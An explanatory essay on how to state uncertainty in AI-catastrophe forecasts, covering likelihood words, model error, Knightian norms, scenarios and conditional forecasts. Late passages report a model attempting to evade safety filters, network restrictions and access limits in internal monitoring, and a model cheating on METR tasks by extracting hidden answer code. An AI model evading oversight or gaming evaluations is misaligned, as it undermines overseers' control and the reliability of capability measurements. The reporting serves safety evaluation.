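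Under the stricter reading, the analyst should not say "unlikely", because her evidence is limited and agreement is low. An IPCC author in her position would report only those two grades. That is honest about what she doesn't know, but the same grades would describe an analyst whose models gave 60% and 90%. A government deciding whether to halt AI development would want to know whether the estimates are high or low, and she can at least tell it that both her models give probabilities far below 50%. The IPCC's rule suits an institution whose authority depends on not overstating its findings, but an adviser who has to help with a decision probably has to say more.

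AI forecasters should adopt the IPCC's rule against using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. The phrase stands for a probability of about 50%, and someone who knows nothing about a question has no basis for that estimate.

NIU also argues that some pairs seem to make no sense, as when analysts write that Sylvania will almost certainly invade Freedonia tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this. Such a pair isn't always contradictory, but there is a limit to how unstable an extreme probability can be. A forecaster's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities she expects to hold after learning more. Suppose she is at 97%, and there is a chance *x* that she will fall to 50% or below. The average is then at most 0.5*x* + (1 − *x*), which is at least 0.97 only if *x* is 6% or less. A forecaster who thinks she might well change her mind should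 therefore not say "almost certain".

The limit is just as tight at the bottom of the scale. A forecaster at 3% can expect at most a 6% chance of rising to 50%. The analyst at 11% has much more room and could easily have an even chance of ending up at 20%. But a small probability can still grow by a large factor. Someone at one in a million might have a one-in-a-thousand chance of moving to one in a thousand, which would be a very important change if the event were a catastrophe.

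### How people read the words

Fixed scales help only if readers use them. David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities they thought were intended. The largest version of the study, published in 2014, had more than 10,000 participants in 24 countries. Their answers tended to be closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they read "very likely" as less likely than it was meant to be and "very unlikely" as more likely. Participants who saw the numerical range printed beside the phrase gave answers closer to the official meanings than those who could consult the IPCC's table.

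That is a good reason to print numbers beside the words, but the analyst should print her own range. Writing "unlikely (0–33%)" would replace her 18-point range with a 33-point one. Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer a specific range to a term from the table when authors have enough information to give a range.

Another approach is to choose ranges that suit the readers. Psychologists have derived a scale of four phrases from how people already use them, and found that it communicated probabilities better than the IPCC's scale. According to the UK government, research also guided the yardstick, and its ranges match ordinary readers' understanding as closely as possible. The yardstick uses words because a figure such as 55% might seem more precise than the evidence justifies.

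Words can also imply advice in a way that numbers don't. The psychologists Karl Teigen and Wibecke Brun found that phrases differ in which outcome they emphasize. "There is some possibility" draws attention to the event happening, while "it is unlikely" draws attention to it not happening, even if the speaker has the same probability in mind. The analyst could therefore push a minister towards different decisions by describing her 11% as "a real possibility" or as "very unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues also mention evidence that people interpret these phrases differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are, which makes words an especially poor way to state how likely a catastrophe is.

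Some officials worry that admitting uncertainty will make the public trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, one of them on the BBC News website. Participants read statistics on subjects such as unemployment and global warming. Some saw only the figure, some saw it with a numerical range, and some saw it with a remark that it was uncertain. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to publish a range, but the figures in the study described facts that had been measured. A range such as "between 2% and 20%" for an event without precedent is much odder to read, and people might trust it less.

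Qualifications can also get lost when other people summarise a report. In *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, the political scientist Roger Pielke describes a preprint by Galiani and colleagues that compared about 114,000 pairs of matching claims from IPCC reports and newspapers. Three language models scored each pair, partly on whether the later version leaned towards the more severe end of the original range. Between the IPCC's technical summaries and its summaries for policymakers, the average shift was between 4% and 13% of the largest shift the scoring allowed. The result is preliminary, because the data are not yet public and language models did the scoring. Still, an analyst who writes "2% to 20%" should expect somebody to report it as "up to 20%".

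### Accuracy lost by rounding

Rounding a numerical forecast to a phrase loses information, even for readers who know the scale. Friedman, Zeckhauser and colleagues measured the loss in 2018 by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament to categories like those in Directive 203 and scoring them again. Accuracy fell consistently, and the best forecasters lost the most. The finer distinctions that many people had dismissed as false precision therefore contained real information.

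Under the Brier score, reporting a number other than one's credence adds an expected loss equal to the square of the gap between them. Forecasters with credences of 21% and 44% would both say "unlikely" on the American scale. If a scorer treated "unlikely" as 32.5%, the middle of the category, each would lose about 0.013. The loss is larger for wide categories, and it affects only forecasters who could tell 21% from 44%.

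Nobody knows whether anyone can make such distinctions about AI catastrophe. The tournament asked about elections, wars and treaties, and most questions had answers within a year. An analyst with no reason to prefer 9% to 13% loses nothing by giving them the same label. Low probabilities need separate treatment because the Brier score barely penalises exaggerating a tiny risk, so a study that relies on it can hardly detect the errors that would matter most for AI.

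The analyst's label also needs to be precise enough for the decision. A government that would halt AI development if the risk were above 10% cannot use "very unlikely" on the American scale, because the phrase covers both 6% and 19%. "Unlikely" on the IPCC scale has the same problem. The analyst could instead say whether her estimate is above or below 10%, but then she would again have to decide how to weight her models.

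### "Cannot rule out" and "very low"

AI developers have their own vocabulary, and it affects which systems they release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities, has a level called Critical for hacking. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an unreleased model, had reached this level.

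The phrase means only that something is possible, or in Lohn's terms, that its Plausibility is above zero. Someone could have written it whether they thought the chance was 2% or 90%. Tarre's *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (2026) changed it to "may", and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also used "may meet" on 18 August. By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra does meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

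Kent thought intelligence analysts needed a word like "possible" for matters too important to omit but too obscure to be given odds. OpenAI could defend its August phrase in the same way. It was using evaluations that were a few days old to decide on precautions, so it needed to know only whether the danger was real enough to act on. It isolated testing, restricted the model's network access and paused internal work that did not meet the new security requirements. Waiting for a reliable probability would have meant continuing that work.

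OpenAI's statement in August that it could not rule out Astra reaching the threshold gave outsiders less to go on than a probability would have. A bank deciding whether to spend money that month on finding flaws in its own software would have acted differently on a 10% chance than on an 80% chance. The statement was also almost impossible to get wrong, because it would have been correct even if Astra had fallen short of the threshold. People could have scored a stated probability of 60% three and a half weeks later.

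The September announcement has no confidence level either, but it describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The model might have seen the answers in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account. Readers can judge from this evidence how well founded the claim is, which they could not do from the words "high confidence" alone.

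Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) rates the model's *alignment risk*, the danger that the model itself will act against people's intentions, as "very low". The summary gives no percentage. It supports the rating by noting that Anthropic had already rated the risk from a more capable model, Claude Fable 5, as very low, and that Opus 5 showed no worrying new tendencies. The same document calls the remaining catastrophic risk from help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". These words don't make clear whether a "very low" risk is negligible.

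Phrases like "very low risk" are also not likelihood words, because risk combines how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. "Very low risk" could mean a remote chance of disaster or a fair chance of something minor. At 11%, the analyst's catastrophe is "very unlikely" by American standards. But it would kill at least a tenth of about 8 billion people, so the expected death toll is at least 88 million, which is not a low risk.

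A label can stay the same while the risk rises. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rated the model's alignment risk "very low", "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". *Claude Opus 5*, by the blogger Zvi, quotes a similar qualification about Opus 5, whose risk Anthropic considers higher than that of models released before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the direction, but without numbers, outsiders can't tell how close the risk is to the top of the category. If six successive releases each raised the risk by half, it would end up about 11 times as high, yet each of the six reports could truthfully describe little change from the previous model.

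A test has *construct validity* if it measures what its users think it measures. A LessWrong post, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, raises this question about an earlier model. Anthropic (2026) had concluded that Opus 4.8 was less capable than its best model and that catastrophic risks remained low with the safeguards in place. The post objects that Anthropic relied on such a comparison when it decided to skip some tests, although the comparison did not necessarily justify skipping them. The objection applies to any rating that one model inherits from another, since a mistake in the first rating carries over to all the later ones.

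Anthropic gives numbers for events it can count. Its monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company found occasional attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to gain illegitimate access to a service. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. Knight would have called this a statistical probability, and it is useful for predicting how often such attempts will happen next month. No similar count exists for catastrophes caused by a model, so the company describes that risk as "very low".

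## Separating the model's answer from the overall judgement

The analyst's 11% is her *model-based estimate*, the probability of catastrophe if one of her two models is right. If both could be wrong, she also has an *overall estimate* to report, which allows for that chance. Forecasters publish both kinds of figure, often without saying which, and a listener who mistakes one for the other may think the forecaster is claiming to know more about the future than anyone could.

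### Two conventions for reporting a belief

The AI researcher Richard Ngo described this misunderstanding in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023). People who follow what he calls inside view norms report what they believe without adjusting for unknown flaws or gaps in their model of the world, while people who follow Knightian norms adjust for these first. His example is someone who can't imagine any plausible future in which humanity and aliens cooperate. Under Knightian norms, she might still put the chance of cooperation at 10%, 20% or 30%, because she knows how little anyone can foresee about aliens.

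Ngo thinks Knightian norms are reasonable for such subjects because the hardest part is often finding the right question. Someone who wondered 200 years ago whether physics would be the fastest-moving science in 2023 would have compared it with every science he could imagine, and computer science would not have been among them. Other questions are confused from the start, such as how heavy phlogiston is. (Chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance of that name.)

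Ngo imagines a conversation in which a woman puts her credence in an existential catastrophe from AI at 90%. A man asks how she can be so sure of something unprecedented, when direct evidence is so hard to gather. She answers that she has thought about it a lot and sees hardly any plausible way for humanity to survive. He says nobody can forecast well enough to justify that confidence, and both get frustrated. Her 90% is a model-based estimate, but he takes it for an overall one. He would set aside more than 10% for flaws in the model alone, so 90% seems impossible to him. She wants to explain the case for the risk and he wants to hear it, but they never get to it. Ngo writes that his own debate with Yudkowsky kept going wrong in this way.

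He recommends wording that works whatever allowance for error the listener assumes. Where possible, people should make claims about their models, such as "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive", instead of saying that everyone will die. Claims about the world should use words that would still be accurate with a much larger or smaller allowance, so "We're probably all going to die" is better than "we're all going to die". Anyone who gives a number should say what it includes, for example by calling it "90% doom on my inside view" and adding that most people would allow for more unknown flaws.

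Ngo admits that this has less rhetorical force, and it also gives the listener less information. He says that someone who hears that there are few paths to survival might conclude that the chance of catastrophe is 10%, 50% or 90%. He thinks this matters little, because the listener can now ask about the paths. That is a good answer when two people have time to talk, but a government that would halt AI development above 10% still needs to know which of the three figures to use.

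### The arithmetic of model error

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to get from a model-based estimate to an overall one. A scientific report can give only the probability of a catastrophe if its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

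The first product is the report's answer multiplied by the chance that its argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the *fallback*, which is the probability of catastrophe in that case.

In their example, a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A careful reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the overall estimate is about a thousand times the report's figure. The chance of a flawed argument may be even higher than one in a thousand. A statistical analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of them if all received the scrutiny that the leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

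Ord and colleagues sort the possible flaws into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was inadequate because nobody then knew about radioactivity, which supplies extra heat. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. A colleague could check the analyst's sums in a few minutes. The analyst worries most about an error like Kelvin's, because both of her models rest on untested theories about how well people can oversee very capable systems.

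A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, used about 30 steps to argue that the chance of its destroying the Earth was below 2 in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the case had relied on the Earth's survival without allowing for the anthropic shadow, a bias that Thomas argues does not arise. After correcting for it, they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. So even when a safety case turns out to be flawed, the chance of disaster may still be very low.

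Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who co-wrote a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody's reasoning is that reliable. If the argument had a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, and a disaster had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in that case, the overall risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰ but still negligible. The 10⁻⁴⁰ figure is therefore almost useless as an estimate of the overall risk, but people would need a much larger allowance for error before they had reason to worry.

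Several independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the allowance. Ord and colleagues praise Mangano's written analysis for containing three such arguments. The first is that any black holes the collider made would decay at once. The second is that if they didn't decay, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. The third is that if they could shed it, similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before the Earth was in danger. The analyst's two models give different answers, so they don't support each other in this way.

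Model error matters most when a model gives an extreme answer. Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, imagines an election model that gives the incumbent more than a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If there is a 1% chance that the model is broken, and the incumbent has a 50% chance of losing in that case, the overall chance of losing is about 0.5%, at least five million times the model's figure.

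A milder version of this happened before the 2016 American presidential election. The Princeton Election Consortium's *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?* defended a model that had given Hillary Clinton a 98–99% chance of winning. It also said that a more cautious assumption would lower this to about 95%, and that probabilities above 90% are difficult to estimate. The rival site FiveThirtyEight gave her a 60–70% chance, and she lost. Her loss was 15 to 40 times as probable under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under the Consortium's headline figure, but only 6 to 8 times as probable as under the 95% figure. One election can't show which model was better in general, but changing a single assumption removed much of this difference.

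### When neither of the analyst's models is right

Suppose the analyst puts a weight of 0.5 on her 2% model, 0.3 on her 20% model and 0.2 on neither. These weights are her own judgement. The two models contribute 0.5 × 2% + 0.3 × 20%, or 7%, to the overall estimate. The contribution of the remaining 0.2 depends on the fallback.

| Chance of catastrophe if both models are wrong | Overall estimate |
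|---|---|
| 0% | 7% |
| 8.75% | 8.75% |
| 15% | 10% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 100% | 27% |

If she assumes that one of the models is right, her model-based estimate is 7% divided by 0.8, or 8.75%. Her overall estimate is higher than this if the fallback is above 8.75% and lower if it is below. The overall estimate exceeds the government's 10% threshold only if the fallback is above 15%. Ord and colleagues observe that model error hardly changes a moderate probability, perhaps from 10% to 10.001%, but they are considering arguments that are very unlikely to be flawed. When the chance of a flaw is one in five, the correction can change the policy by moving the estimate across the threshold.

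Ngo suggests that the best way to give explicit credences under Knightian norms is probably "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". The analyst's would be 7% true, 73% false and 20% Knightian, which has the same form as one of Lohn's triplets. But Ngo warns that people, himself included, often reduce this to two numbers by adding the Knightian part to "false". They treat as "true" whichever claim they think bears the burden of proof. Someone who thinks worried people must prove the danger would report the analyst's view as a 7% chance of catastrophe, while someone who thinks AI companies must prove their systems safe would report a 73% chance of safety, and so a 27% chance of catastrophe. They would seem to disagree about AI, but their only disagreement would be about who bears the burden of proof. Ngo calls the practice unprincipled, and it is one reason he advises against reporting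 credences on such subjects.

The man in his invented conversation reasons the same way. A woman might be certain of catastrophe if her model is right, give the model a 20% chance of being wrong, and put the chance of catastrophe at 50% in that case. Her overall estimate would then be 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50%, or 90%. An allowance of more than 10% for model error therefore rules out an overall estimate of 90% only for someone who counts every unforeseen future as safe.

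Ngo argues that putting a number on flaws nobody can identify is contradictory only if forecasters base the estimate on the model's content. They can base it instead on the kind of evidence behind the model, such as how long they have thought about the subject and how many successful predictions they have made. This is close to Knight's idea of judging a manager's next opinion by his past ones. The method gives a rough size for the allowance but no fallback. It suggests a large allowance for the analyst, whose models have made no successful predictions about systems beyond human oversight.

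Her estimate of model error could also be mistaken, and so could her estimate of that mistake. Ord and colleagues address this by applying their argument to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, the remaining 10% chance of one in a million would bring the overall figure to about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's estimate. Further doubts don't necessarily cancel the first correction.

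### Which figure to publish

Ngo thinks that reporting full uncertainty, including the Knightian part, is a natural convention because people often can't tell where ordinary uncertainty ends and Knightian uncertainty begins. But when a forecaster adjusts for other people's opinions, there is a case for reporting the unadjusted figure. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* describes a person whose own judgement gives a credence of 0.8, but who lowers it to 0.6 after considering what her peers think. Lewis says the 0.8 is usually more helpful to publish. If ten forecasters each move towards the group before publishing, anyone who averages their answers counts the group's opinion many times over.

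Ngo distinguishes Knightian norms from the modesty of deferring to peers who disagree. A forecaster should allow for flaws in her model that she can't foresee, even if everybody agrees with her. But if she publishes only "0.6", readers can't tell whether she lowered her model's probability because her peers disagreed or because she distrusted the model. It is better to publish both the model's probability and her overall judgement, and to explain why they differ.

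Some AI forecasters already report their model's output separately from their overall judgement. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI will reach milestones such as the full automation of coding. In January 2026, Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind it, put his overall median for that milestone about a year and a half later than the model's output. For a later milestone, roughly AGI, his estimate was a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. Readers can dispute his reasons for these adjustments without rejecting the model. A year and a half is a modest correction compared with the difference between the group's last two models, the newer of which puts the automation of coding about three to five years later.

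### Doubt that isn't reassuring

Readers who commented on Ngo's post accepted much of his advice but questioned the reasoning behind it. One objected to the suggestion that people who confidently predict a catastrophe must trust their models too much. This reader expected many of their own ideas about AGI to be wrong and was more pessimistic for that reason, arguing that if people can't predict something as basic as when an AI system will understand its own situation, they seem unlikely to control it. Another reader made the more general point that doubt about a model lowers the estimated risk only if the forecaster's starting beliefs, which they fall back on when the model fails, are reassuring.

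The arithmetic supports them, since the analyst's estimate falls only if her fallback is below 8.75%. The right fallback depends partly on which outcome needs more things to go right. If survival requires a difficult piece of engineering to work the first time, confusion among the engineers makes disaster more likely. But disaster may instead require a long chain of particular events, in which case being wrong about the chain probably makes disaster less likely. Sceptics and worriers about AI start from different assumptions about this, so doubting their models may not bring their estimates any closer.

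### Saying where a model would break

Another reader proposed that speakers name the conditions under which their models fail. A speaker might be 90% confident of catastrophe if OpenAI built AGI of a certain ability, assuming that the company kept treating risks as it does now, that running many copies stayed cheap, and that AI could improve itself as far as the speaker expects. Listeners could then ask what would happen if any of these assumptions were false.

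Someone in the thread replied that this is too specific to count as Knightian uncertainty. If a speaker knows what being wrong about self-improvement would look like, the model already covers that possibility. The deeper worry is that "self-improvement" may turn out not to be a useful way to think about AI at all. The first reader answered that if a model is made of testable parts, some part would fail when events diverged from it. That failure would give a forecaster reason to stop relying on the model, but it wouldn't supply the probability to use next.

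Naming the conditions can still shrink the part that the analyst can't analyse. Neither of her models covers people who deliberately use AI to kill. Suppose she moves half of the 0.2 weight she gave to the unknown to a third model, which covers such attacks and gives a 10% chance of catastrophe. The three models together now contribute 8%, leaving a weight of 0.1 for the unknown, so her overall estimate lies between 8% and 18% instead of between 7% and 27%.

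Exchanges like this led one reader to prefer the name "model error" to "Knightian uncertainty". When another reader recommended Soares's case against giving Knightian uncertainty special treatment, the first reader pointed out that Ngo doesn't, because he estimates it like any other uncertainty. Ngo agreed that "Knightian" wrongly suggests something nobody can reduce, but thought it captured a large group of disagreements that keep people from discussing AI productively. "Model error" is the better name for the second product in the formula, because anyone who uses the formula has already put a number on it. The name suits confused questions less well, because some of them have no answer for a better model to find. For example, phlogiston has no weight to estimate because it doesn't exist.

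### Disagreements that better wording can't remove

The most serious objection was that some of these disputes are real disagreements rather than misunderstandings. One reader took Cowen to believe that civilisation has done well by being optimistic about the unknown and letting people act on their own judgement, and that it should continue to do so. Yudkowsky thinks that is the wrong way to reason about AI, whatever worked for earlier technologies. The two would still disagree if Yudkowsky replaced his "more than 90%" with "at least 10%".

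Ngo agreed that there are deep philosophical disagreements here, but wasn't sure they matter much once people discuss the details of AI. He thought careful phrasing helps with an earlier step, persuading people that the worry isn't crazy. He wished he could have set Knightian uncertainty aside in his debate with Yudkowsky, so that he could have been more curious and less annoyed. He also said that such uncertainty often makes little difference to action, since people can't plan for possibilities they can't conceive of. The analyst's case is an exception, because the probability of those possibilities can affect the government even if it can't conceive of them. A reader gave a starker exception, that nobody should start a world war unless they are very certain it is the best course. An allowance for the unknown can therefore rule out an action even when it doesn't change the ranking of theories.

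Another reader insisted that people who appeal to the unknown also need to give an argument. Critics can attack each step of a twelve-step case for AI risk, but they have nothing to attack when someone says only that nobody can know. The reader's example of a good argument for unpredictability was that even a superintelligence could not predict the path of a pinball beyond a certain number of bounces. This argument is specific about the limit and the conditions under which it holds. It also has a gap, because a skilled player needs to see only far enough ahead to make the next shot. An argument that nobody can predict AI's long-term effects would similarly leave open whether people, or an AI system, could steer them step by step.

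In *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (2024), Ngo argues that people should reason mainly with models, which can be more or less true, instead of with statements that are simply true or false. For example, in a model of the Earth as a sphere, every point on the surface is equally far from the centre, which isn't true of the real Earth because it has mountains. The model is still good for astronomy, though useless for finding somewhere to ski. This gives his earlier advice a firmer basis, because a claim about a model can be exactly right even if the model fits the world only roughly. He adds that public discussion makes little progress without a principled way to distinguish credences based on rigorous models from those based on vague speculation. He thinks nobody has a sophisticated enough model of superintelligence to be very confident about it.

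Ngo's essay also raises a difficulty for the analyst's weights. He argues that Bayesian reasoning suits cases where people have already listed all the relevant hypotheses and only one is exactly true. Neither of her models is likely to be exactly true, so a weight of 0.5 on the first can't be the chance that it is. A critic commented on the essay that degrees of truth don't help. When someone says a shop is 500 metres away, the useful question is how many metres off that might be, which is a distance rather than a degree of truth. Ngo concedes that he can't yet define degrees of truth.

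Ord and colleagues had already suggested a more practical test, which is whether a model is adequate. An adequate model predicts the features that matter as precisely as the question requires. Newton's mechanics isn't exactly true, but it is adequate for many purposes. The analyst's 0.5 can then stand for the chance that her first model gives roughly the right probability of catastrophe. If developers repair most dangerous faults but oversight fails in a few systems, both models are partly true but perhaps neither is adequate, in which case that future belongs in her remaining 0.2.

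## Scenarios, conditional forecasts and agreed warning signs

The analyst had to make up the three weights and the fallback behind her overall estimate. She can leave them out if she gives no overall estimate. She would tell the government how likely a catastrophe is if human oversight keeps working and how likely it is if oversight fails, without saying which will happen. Official reports already describe the pace of AI progress in this way, and some forecasters give dates that hold only under a stated condition.

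### Four futures without probabilities

The International AI Safety Report is roughly the AI equivalent of the IPCC's climate assessments. In the 2026 edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues conclude that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and that experts largely disagree about which is most likely. They use four scenarios that Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

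| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | The speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Act as useful assistants on clearly defined tasks | The discovery of antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Do many professional tasks that take people a month, under general direction | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
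| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work and pursue broad goals by themselves | DNA sequencing, which improved faster and faster from 2000 to 2020 |

Hobbs and colleagues do not assign probabilities to the four scenarios because they consider the future of AI too uncertain. The experts they consulted had little confidence in their own predictions, and the evidence was too weak to discount any of the scenarios.

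Bengio and colleagues do report forecasters' probabilities for narrower questions. In one pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. The median rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These figures are relevant to the fourth scenario but can't serve as its weight, because AI could progress that fast without matching people at most cognitive work.

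### The weights that readers add

The main argument for leaving out the weights is that they would be guesses, and readers would remember a guess of 15% long after they had forgotten the reasons for it. Readers might also stop preparing for any scenario with a low number. Bengio and colleagues call planning for several scenarios essential because they think governments risk both underestimating new capabilities and overreacting to technical advances that never find a practical use.

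But a government has to divide its budget among those plans, and it can't do that sensibly without some idea of which scenarios are more likely. If the report gives no weights, readers will supply their own, and the easiest choice is to treat the scenarios as equally likely. A reader of the OECD's list would then give "progress accelerates" a 25% chance. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios under three trajectories. Only one scenario, "Take-Off", falls under the last trajectory, in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Equal weights give it a 20% chance if applied to the scenarios and 33% if applied to the trajectories. The probability depends on how the possibilities are grouped, which is also why "we don't know, so 50%" failed.

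Choosing the scenarios also involves judging how likely they are. A key UK government finding is that AI capabilities will continue to increase, which rules out the OECD's first scenario.

A list of scenarios without probabilities also goes out of date in a way that is hard to see. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and in their first scenario progress stops soon after that. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied the effect of AI on research inside Anthropic. As Zvi recounts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress could still stall before 2030, but probably not at the 2025 level. If Hobbs and colleagues had given the first scenario a 20% chance, they could now lower that figure, but without one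 they can only keep the scenario or drop it.

### Dates that depend on a condition

A *conditional forecast* states how likely something is, or when to expect it, if some condition holds. The AI Futures Project published several in 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought forward the forecast dates for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Daniel Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The project did not at first make clear whether that date allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down.

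In an appendix to its August update, the AI Futures Project admitted that its supporting documents implied that its forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none. The project decided that its future forecasts would describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible.

It is sensible for a forecast to assume no restrictions on AI, because a government deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. The assumption also avoids the circularity that arises when a published forecast changes the outcome. If an alarming forecast leads the government to restrict AI, and AI then advances more slowly, that doesn't make the forecast wrong, because it assumed no restrictions.

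But the condition is easily left out. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They mean an AI that a company would rather use on its own than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They include the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" in the text but leave it out of the headline, which says that the intelligence explosion looks likely to happen in 2027 after all. Later that month, therandomarchivist, who writes a small personal blog, wrote in *2027* that several leading forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and also left out the condition.

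A conditional probability can differ greatly from the overall one. Suppose that a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows AI down and a 10% chance if somebody does. If a slowdown has a 30% chance, the overall probability is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. A forecaster could therefore truthfully say that the researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows AI down, while believing that it probably won't arrive that year.

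A forecast may still be conditional even if it sounds complete. In August, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project got a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model behind the group's forecasts. He lowered this to 60%, mainly to allow for things the model might have missed, and called the result his "all-things-considered" view. The 60% was still conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible.

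The two conditions also differ slightly. If a recession cut investment in AI, progress would no longer be as fast as is technically feasible, but nobody would have slowed it deliberately. The word "substantial" is also vague. If a government delays one company's training run by two months, and no superhuman researcher appears in 2027, the forecasters could say that their condition was not met, while critics say that the forecast was wrong. The forecasters could prevent this dispute by defining a substantial slowdown in advance, for example as a law or agreement that cuts the computing power available for training by at least a quarter.

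### One result for each assumption

Technical assumptions can matter as much as political ones. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project's model partly on the grounds that changing a single disputed number can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The number controls whether the length of tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially.

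The AI Futures Project also saw this as a serious weakness. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on the revenue of AI companies. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. But the same people had guessed the inputs to all three, and they acknowledged that they might have been biased towards confirming their existing views. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if three separate teams had reached it.

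When an assumption matters this much, a forecaster or tester can publish a separate result for each version of it. METR (2026) did so in June for OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was unusually hard to measure because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

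| How METR counts attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The average of the three figures is at least 117 hours, which does not match any of the ways of counting cheating attempts. The figures measure different things. The 11.3-hour figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to know how long a task it can give the model and expects it to follow the rules. The figure of over 270 hours shows how capable the model would appear to a tester who accepted solutions obtained by cheating. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the top of the resulting interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time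 work.

If cheating were rare, the three rules would give nearly the same result. A gap of more than twentyfold between the figures shows that the model cheats often enough to affect the measurement, which the average would not show. The table also separates uncertainty about the rule from uncertainty due to limited data, which is large even under METR's usual rule.

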